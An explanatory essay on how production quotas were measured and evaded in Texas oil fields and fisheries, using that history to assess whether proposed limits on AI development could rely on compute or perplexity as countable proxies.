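# Measurable output and quota enforcement: oil, fisheries and artificial intelligence

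## What a quota has to count

A quota is a fixed maximum amount that a named holder may produce, catch or use in a set period. Texas began imposing quotas on its oil fields in 1928, and fisheries agencies impose them on fish stocks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed comparable limits on developing artificial intelligence (AI). Any such limit has little effect unless someone can show that a particular holder exceeded it.

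Suppose a regulator lets an oil lease, a tract on which a single company has the right to drill, produce 100 barrels a day. This limit is called the lease's allowable. Suppose also that a trawler's owner may catch 50 tonnes of cod this season. To prove a breach on the lease, an inspector has to know how many barrels came up, on which days, and that they came from this lease and not the one next door.

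A trawler's catch is harder to measure because weight alone isn't enough. Fifty tonnes of haddock doesn't count against a cod quota, and cod from a different area may count against a different limit. Karp and McElderry, in *Catch monitoring by fisheries observers in the United States and Canada*, write that managers need to tie each catch to the correct gear and management area as well as know its size. They add that even a perfect record at the dock would be incomplete, because crews in most fisheries throw some fish back, whether or not the rules allow it.

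### Why oil fields and fisheries came to have limits

Under the American rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it drained from beneath a neighbour's land, so an owner who leaves oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbour. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* describes what followed in West Texas. By 1927 the new Yates field was producing more than 192,000 barrels a day and had no pipeline. William Farish, the president of Humble Oil, offered to build one if the operators agreed to limit production, but several large companies did not join and the overproduction continued. At the Hendrick field, another big find of the period, careless drilling let in water that ruined more than half the wells within a year of discovery. The price there fell to 10 cents a barrel.

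In 1928 the Railroad Commission, the state agency that regulates Texas oil, ordered the Hendrick field to cut production to 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of what it could produce. The Commission divided the field into 40-acre units. It split half of the total equally among the units and the other half in proportion to their production, so a unit with 1% of the field's production got 750 barrels a day on top of its equal share. At the Yates field, the Commission gave three-quarters of the weight to how much a well could produce. Officials therefore had to measure twice, once to set the quota and again to check whether the operator kept to it. Wildcatters defied the Hendrick order, but within a year the price had recovered, and the field gained an estimated 20 to 50% in working life.

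A fish in open water likewise belongs to nobody until somebody catches it, so a skipper who holds back leaves it for the next boat. Governments intervene to curb the resulting overfishing and to prevent conflict between groups of fishermen, according to Kuperan and Sutinen's *Blue Water Crime*. In the 1980s, the most common rule in American federal waters was an annual catch limit for a whole fishery, according to Sutinen's *Enforcement of the MFCMA*, a study of the main federal fisheries law. When the recorded catch reached the limit, the fishery closed.

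A total allowable catch, which limits the fleet as a whole, requires only a running sum of everyone's landings. Williams and Corral point out in *Fisheries monitoring* that when the limit is divided among named boats, monitors must track individual landings and trades in quota.

### Output limits and input limits

An output limit caps what the holder produces or catches, while an input limit caps the means, such as days at sea or, in AI, computing power. The law that Sutinen studied allowed both, providing for catch limits as well as closed zones and seasons, restrictions on gear and vessels, and limits on who could fish.

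Some input limits are much easier to check than catch limits. An officer in an aircraft can readily see a boat inside a closed zone, whereas Sutinen calls breaches of catch limits "usually impossible" to detect from the air. But inputs have no fixed relation to the catch. A day at sea brings in more fish as boats and gear improve, a drift known as effort creep.

### Five tests for a quantity

A quantity can be easy to name and still make a poor basis for a limit. To serve, it should pass five tests:

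1. It has a defined unit, so that two people measuring the same thing get the same number.
2. Someone other than the regulated party can observe it.
3. An inspector can attribute it to one holder.
4. It is hard to hide, or to relabel as something the limit does not cover.
5. It moves with the harm: when the count rises, so does the damage that the limit exists to prevent.

What inspectors can observe depends largely on where they inspect. Sutinen found that officers at the dock can check species, sizes and quantities more cheaply and completely than officers at sea, but cannot reliably tell where the crew caught the fish or with what gear. This leaves room for relabelling, because a cod from a closed area looks just like a legal one. Inspecting the few firms that buy fish straight from the boats costs even less, but is useless for checking an individual vessel's quota.

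Quota holders can care as much as the government does about who caught what. Karp and McElderry describe a Pacific whiting fishery in which the companies behind 16 factory trawlers divided the quota among their vessels. All 16 trawlers voluntarily carried observers, and everyone used the observers' data to check that no vessel took more than its share.

The quantity a quota counts seldom matches exactly the harm it is meant to limit. At the Hendrick oil field, a cap on barrels addressed the glut directly but the flooded wells less directly, since bad drilling had caused the flooding.

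*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a similar list of criteria for a metric that regulators could use to decide which AI models deserve a closer look. The metric should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to circumvent and allow outside verification. The list leaves out attribution, but it adds that officials should be able to measure the quantity before a model's release, and that the quantity should track cost so that small firms escape the burden. Early measurement matters less for oil, because a regulator can subtract any excess from the next month's allowable. The paper also intends its metric as a first filter, where mistakes are less serious than in a quota. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing, whereas a quota would prevent the model from being built.

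### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by keeping it. Sutinen and Andersen (1985), in *The Economics of Fisheries Law Enforcement*, joined that idea to a model of a fish stock and the fleet that exploits it. In its simplest form the condition is that a breach pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain over staying within the limit, p is the probability of detection and F is the penalty. Strictly, p has to cover everything between the offence and the fine. Sutinen breaks it into detection, prosecution, and conviction or settlement, and the chances multiply. If officers detect one breach in ten, prosecute half of those and win 80% of the cases, p is 4%.

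In fisheries, the expected penalty for a violation can be far smaller than the gain. Kuperan and Sutinen report that flagrant violators of closed-area and mesh-size rules in the north-eastern United States grossed about $15,000 a trip in the 1980s. Fines typically ran from $3,000 to $15,000, and the odds of detection in regulated fisheries are typically below 1%. Even with 1% odds and a $15,000 fine, the expected penalty is only $150. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million to outweigh $15,000, and courts will not impose sanctions so far out of proportion to the offence. The violators' true gain was smaller than their gross revenue, but it would have to be below $150 for the expected penalty to outweigh it.

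Yet between 50 and 90% of fishermen normally comply, and many say they want to do the right thing. Compliance is sometimes lower. About three-quarters of the 318 Malaysian fishermen whom Kuperan and Sutinen surveyed had fished in a prohibited coastal zone. The condition is best read as a measure of temptation, and it matters most for the 5 to 10% of fishers who, according to Williams and Corral, chronically break the rules and respond only to coercion.

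Raising F has a drawback besides reluctant judges. *On avoidance activities in fishery enforcement models* shows that under some conditions heavier fines make fishermen work harder to escape detection, which undoes part of the deterrent. Raising p costs money. The American government spent more than $220 million on its fisheries law in the 1985 fiscal year, nearly 60% of it on enforcement.

The precision of the count affects p, as do patrols and inspections. At 100 barrels a day, the lease's allowable for a 30-day month is 3,000 barrels. Suppose the inspector measures each month's output with a random error whose standard deviation is 2%, or 60 barrels, so that about two readings in three fall within 60 barrels of the truth. If the inspector fines every reading above 3,000, an operator who produces exactly 3,000 will pay a fine in half of all months. No court would accept that for long, so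 the inspector allows a tolerance band and acts only on readings above 3,120, two standard deviations over the limit. The same operator now faces a false charge about once in 44 months.

The band protects the dishonest operator too. Suppose that oil sells for $50 a barrel, that the extra barrels cost nothing to pump, and that every reading above the band leads to a fine:

| Barrels over the allowable | Gain | Chance of a reading above 3,120 | Fine needed to remove the gain |
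|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $3,000 | 16% | about $18,900 |
| 120 | $6,000 | 50% | $12,000 |
| 240 | $12,000 | 98% | about $12,300 |

Deterring small cheating takes a larger fine than deterring gross cheating. With a less accurate gauge, the excess an operator can take at a given risk and the fine needed to deter it both grow in proportion to the error. If the standard deviation is 10%, the band extends to 3,600 barrels, the operator can take 300 extra barrels at the same 16% risk, and the fine has to reach about $94,500.

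Independent measurement errors partly cancel over twelve months, shrinking the error band from 4% of the allowable to a little over 1%. But if a gauge always reads 2% low, averaging its readings won't correct the error, however many the inspector takes. Averaging also does little for a quantity that a holder produces only once or twice a year.

Karp and McElderry warn that monitoring data always contain some error. Every real quota therefore has a band of uncertainty, whether or not it is written into the rules.

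### How an AI model is made and used

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a set structure. Training uses data to adjust the parameters little by little so that the model performs better. The arithmetic this requires runs on specialised chips in data centres, with thousands of chips for the largest models. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total compute. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed.

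The first stage is pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), describes it as training a predictor on a very large body of data. For a language model the data is mostly text, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale.

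The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. He notes that the pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

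Deployment, the use of the finished model, also takes compute. A company may sell access to customers or use the model itself (internal deployment), often to help with research on the next one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a detailed hypothetical example of how a company might divide its compute: 64% to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and the rest to smaller uses and idle machines. They think thorough auditing could hold the error in such figures to about 6%, even if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. A limit based on those figures would need a matching tolerance band.

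Outsiders now have little to audit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and provides some of the company's own figures as a start.

### The argument in premises

What most advocates of a limit want to restrain is capability, the range and difficulty of what a model can do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve it. Amodei runs Anthropic, and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with speed limits on AI development. Capability doesn't come in barrels, however, and that is the root of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

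1. Nobody can enforce a quota without a quantity to count.
2. Oil production and fish catches supplied one.
3. AI capability does not.
4. An enforceable AI quota therefore needs a substitute quantity that passes the five tests.

The nearest published version is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They write that they would rather limit capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. So they limit compute, which they consider relatively easy to define and measure, and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. About 5,300 A100s running at full speed would reach that limit in a week. Their reason is narrower than the third premise because it concerns only prediction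 before training. It leaves open whether someone could measure a finished model's capability well enough, though by then the model would already exist.

Other proposals also use compute as the substitute. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the treaty's compute thresholds and would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, while *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in FLOP allowances. Pachocki prefers to base common limits on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game this measure, because one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly, and so would look weaker than it was.

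Each premise is open to dispute. Williams and Corral repeat a fisheries managers' saying that supports the first: "If you can't measure it, you can't manage it." But a government may impose a limit first and learn to count afterwards. The East Texas field of the 1930s is a challenge to the second, because operators there sold a great deal of oil above their allowables. Anyone who thinks that pretraining loss or a set of benchmarks measures capability well enough will reject the third. The conclusion is that an AI quota needs a substitute, but a good one may not exist. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best measure available for identifying risky models, but they still call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

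## Counting barrels: run tickets, tank gauging and well tests

A well brings up a mixture of oil, gas, salt water and sand. Equipment on the lease separates most of this, and the oil collects in steel tanks. The most important measurement takes place when the oil leaves the tanks for a pipeline or truck, because the buyer then has to pay for it. A run ticket records the transfer. The buyer's gauger measures the oil and signs the ticket, and a witness for the producer may sign it too.

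### Filling in a ticket

The gauger opens a hatch in the tank roof and lowers a weighted steel tape until the weight touches the bottom. The wet mark on the tape gives the depth of the liquid. He takes the oil's temperature, checks for water at the bottom, and draws samples, which he spins in a centrifuge to separate any remaining water and sediment. Then he breaks the seal on the outlet valve and lets the oil run. Afterwards he closes and reseals the valve, notes the seal numbers and measures the depth again.

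A table made for that particular tank converts depth into barrels of 42 US gallons. A tank 12 feet across holds about 1.68 barrels for every inch of depth. Suppose the level drops from 17 feet 6 inches to 2 feet 6 inches, a fall of 180 inches:

180 × 1.68 = 302.4 barrels

The samples contain 0.5% water and sediment, so the gauger multiplies by 0.995 and gets 300.9 barrels. Oil also expands as it warms, and American buyers and sellers settle on its volume at 60°F. A light crude like that of East Texas swells by roughly 0.05% per degree. This oil is at 80°F, so the correction is 1%:

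300.9 × 0.99 = 297.9 barrels

The lease gets credit for 297.9 barrels. Each step is simple but leaves a little room for error or cheating. If the gauger reads the first depth half an inch too low and the second depth half an inch too high, overstates the temperature by two degrees, and writes 0.7% water instead of 0.5%, the ticket shows 295.3 barrels. The difference is less than 1% of the load, and nobody could detect it by looking at the ticket.

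The seller usually wants a high figure and the buyer a low one, which is a good reason to trust a ticket that both have signed. A quota weakens this conflict, because a producer who has used up the allowable would prefer a low figure or no ticket at all, and a refiner may be happy to buy unrecorded oil at a discount. The regulator then needs other records to check the tickets against.

### Comparing a month's records

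Take again the lease with an allowable of 3,000 barrels a month. Ten tickets add up to 2,980 barrels, which looks legal. But the tanks held 150 barrels when the month began and 260 when it ended, so production was:

2,980 + 260 − 150 = 3,090 barrels

The operator has gone over by 90 barrels, though a regulator using the 120-barrel tolerance from the earlier example would let it pass.

Texas required operators to swear to these same entries every month, according to *The History of the East Texas Oil Field* (Silvey 2009), a thesis written in 1938. The Railroad Commission compared the reports with each lease's allowable and with the amount pipeline companies reported taking from the lease. If an operator under-reported sales to a pipeline company that reported honestly, the comparison would immediately reveal the discrepancy.

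To find oil that never entered an honest pipeline, investigators had to look at the refineries. In early 1934 the East Texas field had 60 small refining plants, four of which were filing the required reports. Railway tank-car shipments of their products implied that the plants were refining about 60,000 barrels of crude a day. The wells connected to them had a combined allowable of 18,000 barrels a day. Unless the plants were buying legal oil elsewhere, about 42,000 barrels a day, or 70% of what they refined, was hot oil. Any gasoline that left by truck would have made the amount of hot oil higher.

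Nobody had to gauge a lease tank to get that figure, but it couldn't show which wells had produced the excess. It was good evidence for passing a law, but not for fining a particular operator.

### Production orders and hot oil in East Texas

The East Texas field, discovered in October 1930, was then the largest ever found. Thousands of small operators moved in. The Railroad Commission's first production order for the field took effect on 1 May 1931. Silvey puts the order's limit at 160,000 barrels a day, with increases of 15,000 every fifteen days, but the Texas State Library and Archives Commission puts it at 90,000, rising to 130,000.

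The limit had little effect either way. Producers brought forty suits, federal courts granted temporary injunctions, and the plaintiffs could run their wells wide open until trial. Others simply ignored the order. The Commission had about half a dozen umpires and a few assistants in a field that was gaining 500 wells a month. By 1 June, output had reached 500,000 barrels a day. A federal court held the order invalid on 28 July, according to the chronology *History of Proration*. (Proration is the practice of dividing a permitted total among fields and wells.)

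Governor Ross Sterling then declared martial law, and on 17 August the National Guard shut down every well. Silvey reports that operators complied promptly. A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to check, since a soldier only has to see whether a well is flowing. When the field reopened in September, with limits of about 400,000 barrels a day for the whole field and 225 for each well, enforcement again required measuring output. Operators began exceeding the limits even with troops present.

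In February 1932 a federal judge ruled against Sterling's use of martial law, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in December. The soldiers could still keep the peace but could no longer enforce production limits. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission records that court injunctions blocked all 19 of the Railroad Commission's proration orders that year.

In June 1932 the field's allowable was 325,000 barrels a day. Estimates of the hot oil produced above that limit ranged from 100,000 to 350,000 barrels a day, which suggests how little anyone could count. The oil went through hidden lines, or by truck at night, to refineries that kept no visible records of what they bought. Some operators met inspectors with shotguns, and some inspectors took bribes.

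Silvey describes one attempt to gauge a 55,000-barrel tank at a refinery. The owners ordered the Commission's men off the premises. When the men came back the next day with warrants, the owners had cut down the steel stairway to the top of the tank. Before officials could find another way up, the owners had ample time to run the oil out.

A limit can also fail because it is too loose. In the Senate Committee on Finance's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937), Secretary of the Interior Harold Ickes testified that the field produced 12 million barrels in fifteen days from late April 1933, while the reservoir pressure that drives oil to the surface fell by 65 pounds. He described production at that time as practically uncontrolled, but it averaged 800,000 barrels a day, and his testimony implies that the allowable was then about 850,000. The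 Commission cut the allowable to 550,000 in June. Over the next three and a half years, the field produced 526 million barrels while the pressure fell by 64 pounds.

### Certificates for shipments

Most of the hot oil went to buyers in other states, where Texas had no authority. In July 1933 President Roosevelt banned interstate shipments of hot oil under section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act, the main economic recovery law of the early New Deal. Federal investigators opened an office in Tyler that September and searched the field at night for bypass pipes. A group of operators soon obtained an injunction that barred the investigators from inspecting their refineries and books.

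That case reached the Supreme Court as *Panama Refining v. Ryan*. On 7 January 1935 the Court struck down section 9(c) because Congress had let the President decide whether to ban the shipments without giving him a policy or standard to follow. Its objection was unrelated to whether officials could count the oil.

Congress replaced the provision 46 days later with the Connally Act of 22 February 1935. The Act itself prohibited interstate shipment of "contraband oil" (oil produced, transported or withdrawn from storage in excess of what state law allowed) and anything refined from it. The President could also require a certificate of clearance for oil leaving a particular area. He did so for East Texas on 1 March and set up Federal Tender Board No. 1 at Kilgore to issue the certificates.

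A tender was an application to move a stated quantity of oil. Silvey describes Texas's tender system, which ran alongside the federal one. The Commission approved the first tender for a lease only up to the lease's allowable. Every later movement, including movements of refined products, had to cite the number of the previous tender, so an official could trace a tank car of gasoline back to the lease.

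The federal certificate system also involved carriers and buyers in enforcement. A railway could refuse oil that lacked a certificate without being liable for damages. A carrier or buyer with an apparently valid certificate was safe from penalty or seizure unless it had good reason to doubt it. From 1935 a shipper had to show that oil was legal before it left the field, whereas previously an inspector had to find hot oil and prove it was illegal.

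Seizing oil and refusing certificates mattered because the fines were small. The maximum fine was $2,000, with a possible six months in prison. With crude at a dollar a barrel, selling 2,000 barrels would cover the fine, so the fine alone would rarely have outweighed the gain. But an owner could also lose his oil to seizure, or lose the sale if he was refused a certificate.

Ickes gave the Senate Committee on Finance results for the fiscal year that ended in June 1936. Officials received 6,207 applications covering 224.8 million barrels of crude and products, and withheld approval from 197 of them, covering 2.2 million barrels. The work cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel, or roughly $225,000. The government also brought 98 criminal cases, and 61 had ended in guilty pleas and fines.

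### How much hot oil the system stopped

The available figures point to a large fall in hot oil, but they measure different things:

| Period | Barrels a day | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 1932 | 100,000 to 350,000 | Estimated production above the allowable |
| Early 1934 | About 42,000 | Crude refined in the field, less the allowable of the wells connected to the refineries |
| Year to June 1936 | About 6,000 | Crude and products that federal officials did not clear |

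The last figure leaves out anyone who shipped without papers or sold inside Texas, so it can't be used as an estimate of the hot oil that remained. Ickes thought there were few refusals because shippers didn't apply unless they had reason to think their oil was legal. He also warned that the number couldn't be used to predict how much hot oil would move if controls ended.

There is better evidence of an effect in the gasoline market. In the summer of 1934 oil companies tried to support prices by buying up surplus East Texas gasoline, but the field's refineries kept making more from hot oil. E. B. Swanson, an Interior Department official, recalled people calling the purchases an attempt to "buy the ocean". An early tender board, set up under section 9(c) that October, brought some improvement. According to Ickes, wholesale gasoline prices rose immediately after the new board opened in March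 1935. Charles Francis, a lawyer who had handled the government's hot-oil cases, told the committee much the same. Both men wanted the Act extended, while representatives of fuel dealers opposed the extension.

Several other things had changed by then. The price of East Texas crude had risen from 25 cents a barrel or less in the spring of 1933 to $1 by the end of that September, seventeen months before the Connally Act. It stayed there until January 1936. Texas had cut the field's allowable. In March 1934 it had required refineries to report where their oil came from, and a new federal oil tax gave agents the right to inspect company books. Demand was growing too, with national production up 30% between September 1934 and February 1937.

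The recovery in crude prices therefore can't be attributed to the Act. But higher prices make hot oil more tempting to produce. If production of hot oil fell while the price quadrupled, selling it had probably become much harder, and the certificates, the state's tenders and refinery reports are plausible reasons.

Federal officials stopped using tenders in 1942 and relied on investigators after that. The Interior Department had 92 people on this work in 1948 and about four investigators by April 1966, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Connally Hot Oil Act Amendment* (1966). The department planned to close the office that June, arguing that the states could now enforce their own limits.

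The same hearing gives some idea of what the paperwork was worth. Texas still had about 143,000 barrels of oil sitting in tanks, some of it for more than twenty years, because nobody had established that it was legal. Good oil sold for $3 a barrel. A state lawyer guessed that confiscated oil, which could be sold only for use within Texas, would bring 50 or 75 cents a barrel, or perhaps a dollar. By that guess, proof of legal origin accounted for at least two-thirds of the price.

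### Well tests and the division of the total

Tickets and tenders only show whether a lease produced more than its allowable. To set the allowable, the Commission had to decide how to divide the field's total among its leases, and producers had a stake in which measure it used.

The 1931 order gave each well the same 225 barrels a day, however much it could produce, which rewarded operators for having more wells. Silvey describes an operator who drilled one real well and then moved the machinery to a new spot, where the crew set roughly 100 feet of pipe and ran the engine noisily for as long as real drilling would have taken. He fitted valves to the dummy well and reported it as complete, which saved him $15,000 to $20,000. He fed it oil through a buried line from the real well, so an inspector who gauged the dummy's oil would have found nothing wrong.

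The alternative was to base allowables on capacity. In a potential test, a crew opens a well fully for a set time, runs the oil into a tank and gauges the tank before and after. The Commission shut down East Texas from 6 to 23 April 1933 to test every well. It then set each well's daily allowable at 15% of its hourly flow, so a well that could flow at 600 barrels an hour was allowed 90 barrels a day. Overall limits tightened and new wells shared in the total, so by mid-1936 the percentage had dropped to 2.32%, or about 14 barrels a day for the same well.

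When the total is fixed, a higher test result for one well reduces its neighbours' shares. Suppose two wells each test at 500 barrels an hour and share 200 barrels a day equally. If one operator raises his result to 600, his share rises to 109 barrels and the other falls to 91, although nothing underground has changed. He can do this by leaving the well shut beforehand to build up pressure, or by keeping the test so short that it measures mainly the first rush of oil. Operators could also invent the number, since the Commission often relied on tests they ran themselves.

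Texas exempted its weakest wells, known as marginal wells, from the cuts that applied to the rest, so operators could sometimes profit by reporting a low figure for a well. After a new operator took over one East Texas lease in about January 1961, its output rose from 3,420 barrels a month to as much as 10,474. According to his tests, eight new wells and one old one could each produce 10 to 18 barrels a day, or about 125 in all. When the Commission ran its own tests, experts concluded that the nine together had never been able to produce more than 16 barrels a day. The rest of the oil attributed to them had come from better wells on the lease.

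The same operator had reported nine good wells as marginal, which tripled their combined allowable from 49 barrels a day to about 150. The Commission also suspected those tests but could not prove them wrong. It ordered him to make up 58,061 barrels from future allowables, all for the nine other wells, which produced almost nothing. The lease had stayed within the total on the Commission's schedule throughout, so comparing its run tickets with its allowable would have shown no breach.

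### Capacity and production in OPEC+

Countries have the same incentive as leaseholders. OPEC+, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries plus Russia and other producers, usually sets a country's limit as a cut from a baseline, so a higher baseline allows more production for the same percentage cut. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement until the group promised to raise its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million.

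A government can't easily settle such a dispute with a test like the one in East Texas, because opening every field fully would be expensive and flood the market. In June 2023 OPEC+ instead asked three outside consultancies to assess members' capacity. That November it gave Angola a lower limit for 2024 than the country wanted. Angola rejected the limit and left OPEC within weeks.

In November 2025 ministers approved a new method based on maximum sustainable capacity, which is roughly the output a country can reach fairly quickly and then maintain. They scheduled the assessments for January to September 2026 and intended to use the results for the 2027 baselines. Under this definition a brief surge shouldn't count as capacity, as it could in a short well test. But the method requires more judgment, because assessors have to estimate how fields would perform at rates they may not have reached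 for years.

OPEC+ judges whether countries keep to their limits by using estimates from outside firms and agencies, which it calls secondary sources, instead of governments' own reports. These sources draw on tanker movements, refinery data and industry contacts. They have no run tickets from each field, and oil that a country refines and burns at home is harder for them to track than oil it exports. OPEC+ chooses the sources itself. It dropped the International Energy Agency in 2022, and in 2025 it replaced the US government's Energy Information Administration and one consultancy with three other firms. A country that overproduces is expected to make up the excess with later cuts, much like a Texas lease, but no tender board has to approve its oil before it reaches a buyer.

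### Slanted wells

A run ticket records which tank the oil came from, but it can't establish whose land the oil lay under. The productive sand in East Texas is about 3,600 feet down, and a hole drilled to that depth at a constant 20 degrees from vertical ends about 1,300 feet to one side. An operator with a worthless lease just outside the field could therefore drill at a slant into a neighbour's oil.

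A gauger could measure every barrel from such a well correctly, record it accurately on the run tickets, and find the total within the allowable. The oil's reported origin was false, but the gauger could not detect this from the oil in the tank, because oil from both sides of a property line comes from the same reservoir. Officers at a dock have the same problem with cod from a closed area.

The Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979* records that "recurring rumors" led the agency in May 1962 to call East Texas operators to a hearing on surveys of their wells. An inclination survey measures how far a well leans, using an instrument lowered down the hole, and a directional survey also shows which way the well leans. Investigators eventually found about 380 deviated wells. By then, tickets, monthly reports and tenders had been in use in the field for more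 than 25 years.

That November the Commission set requirements for filing inclination surveys on all new wells. The following year the Texas Supreme Court upheld a rule under which neighbours with probable cause for suspicion could have a well surveyed at their own expense. This was sensible because the neighbours were losing the oil and had more reason to look than an inspector did. The Commission had also tried to keep corrected wells shut until the lost production offset the oil they took while slanted, but in 1964 the same court ruled that it had no power to impose that penalty.

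### Mismeasured oil from Native American lands

In 1989, a special committee of the US Senate investigated a case in which the origin of the oil was clear but the recorded volume was wrong. The committee concluded that Koch Oil, a large buyer of crude from Native American lands in Oklahoma, was taking more oil than it paid for by deliberately mismeasuring it. Senate investigators gauged tanks themselves and compared the results with the company's tickets. Former gaugers described reading a full tank low and an emptied one high, as in the 295.3-barrel ticket.

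Koch's own accounts also showed that it kept ending up with more oil than it had paid for. The committee put the surplus at about $31 million over three years, from Native American and other leases together. Koch denied stealing and said that oil measurement was inexact, but random gauging errors should largely cancel over thousands of loads rather than repeatedly favour Koch.

Buyers and sellers usually check each other's measurements because their interests conflict, but this check had failed because often only the buyer was present. Many of the owners lived on royalties, a share of the value of each barrel, and had nobody at the tank to read the tape. This matters for quotas because a run ticket that records too little oil both underpays the royalty owner and understates the lease's production. A regulator who relied on it would undercount in the producer's favour, even if the producer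 had done nothing wrong.

A federal grand jury investigation of Koch ended in 1992 without charges. In 1999, the jury in a civil suit brought under a law against defrauding the government found that the company had made more than 24,000 false claims about oil from federal and Native American land. Koch settled in 2001 for $25 million.

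## Counting catch: landing records, observers and cameras

Nearly all the oil from a well ends up in a tank, where somebody can gauge it, but much of what a fishing boat catches never reaches a dock. Crews throw back fish that are too small to sell or for which they have no quota. Some also throw back saleable fish to leave room in the quota for bigger ones that fetch more per kilo, a practice known as high-grading. These fish are all called discards, and many of them die.

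Take the trawler with a 50-tonne cod quota. Suppose its nets bring up 62 tonnes over the season. The crew lands the 50 tonnes of larger fish and throws back 12 tonnes of small ones, 90% of which die. The scales at the dock are perfect and the record shows exactly 50 tonnes, but the boat has killed

50 + 0.9 × 12 = 60.8 tonnes

It is within its landing quota and almost 22% over the amount that the quota was supposed to allow.

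A regulator can deal with this in principle by charging dead discards to the quota. New England does so for groundfish, a group of bottom-living species such as cod, haddock and flounder. The Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Northeast Multispecies Fishery* (2026) defines catch as landings plus dead discards. Under that rule the trawler would have to stop after landing about 41 tonnes, because the small fish it had killed and discarded would use up the other nine. This is a better rule, but it gives the skipper a reason to hide the discards, which nobody on the dock can see. If cod sells for $4 a kilo, hiding them is worth about $36,000 a season.

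### What each record can see

The skipper's logbook is the only record that could in principle cover everything: species, discards, gear and fishing location. It is also the easiest to falsify. Beauchamp, Benoît and Duprey (2019), in *Review of catch monitoring tools used in Canadian fisheries*, report that logbooks often show smaller catches, fewer species and more empty hauls than observers' records. Some of these differences are honest errors, since skippers usually estimate their catch by eye.

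A sales slip records the first sale of the fish. It misses discards, fish the crew takes home, and often fish sold privately to a restaurant or to another boat for bait. The seller may understate the amount to save tax or quota, or overstate it if he expects the government to allocate future quotas according to past catches.

In dockside monitoring, an independent checker weighs or counts the fish as they come off the boat. Of 180 Canadian fisheries that answered a survey, 132 used it for at least some landings. Dockside monitoring is usually the most accurate measure of what a boat kept, though the weights need correcting for ice and for fish the crew has already gutted. If gutting removes 15% of a cod's weight, 42.5 tonnes of gutted cod represents 50 tonnes of whole fish. The checker can't see discards but can sometimes find signs of them. If observers at sea measure plenty of small cod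 and hardly any are landed, some crews are probably high-grading.

Observers on board see the discards as well as the retained fish, and know where the crew caught them. But they often estimate weights by eye or from samples, and on boats that fish around the clock they miss whatever happens while they sleep.

Cameras can record day and night, and a reviewer can watch the footage again if someone disputes the count. Footage can show the number and length of fish but not their weight. Reviewers struggle to tell similar species apart and to count the fish when a net empties tonnes of them onto the deck at once. A crew can also obscure the lens or neglect to clean it.

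Cost largely determines which of these methods a fishery uses. The Canadian figures below come from *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* (Stebbins 2011), a presentation by the company that does the monitoring. The American figures are estimates by NOAA Fisheries (2015), the federal agency that manages sea fishing, for two hypothetical fleets, one catching groundfish and the other herring and mackerel.

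| Method | Cost per sea day |
|---|---|
| Cameras, with a sample of footage reviewed (British Columbia) | About C$200 |
| Cameras, with all footage reviewed (British Columbia) | About C$500 |
| Observer (British Columbia) | About C$800 |
| Observer on a groundfish boat (New England) | $710, plus $530 in government costs |
| Observer on a herring or mackerel boat (north-eastern US) | $917, plus $479 in government costs |

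In the hypothetical groundfish fleet, observers are cheaper than cameras only because they cover fewer trips. Observers on 18% of sea days cost the industry $362,100 a year, while cameras throughout the fleet cost just over $1 million. At the same daily rate, observers on every trip would cost about $2 million.

### British Columbia: every trip on camera

Before 2006, British Columbia licensed separate fleets to catch halibut, sablefish, rockfish and other groundfish. These species live together, so each fleet also caught fish that the others were after and threw them back, often dead. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) explains that officials checked the landings but had no reliable way to estimate the discards. Many boats had a crew of one or two, and their owners considered an observer on every trip too expensive.

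The government told the industry to find a way to count the whole catch or lose the fishery. The reform also gave fishermen individual, tradable quotas, which many of them wanted. The reform began in March 2006 and covered more than 200 boats that fish with hooks or traps. A halibut skipper who hauls up rockfish can now lease rockfish quota from someone else instead of dumping them.

For each fishing event (one setting and hauling of the gear), the skipper logs the number of fish of every species, kept or discarded. Cameras record the fish coming over the side, while a satellite receiver and sensors on the winch show where and when the boat was fishing. The crew has to keep all rockfish, partly because the kinds are hard to tell apart on video. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*, before crews release any fish, they must hold it against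 a measuring board in view of the camera. When the boat returns, a dockside checker counts and weighs the catch.

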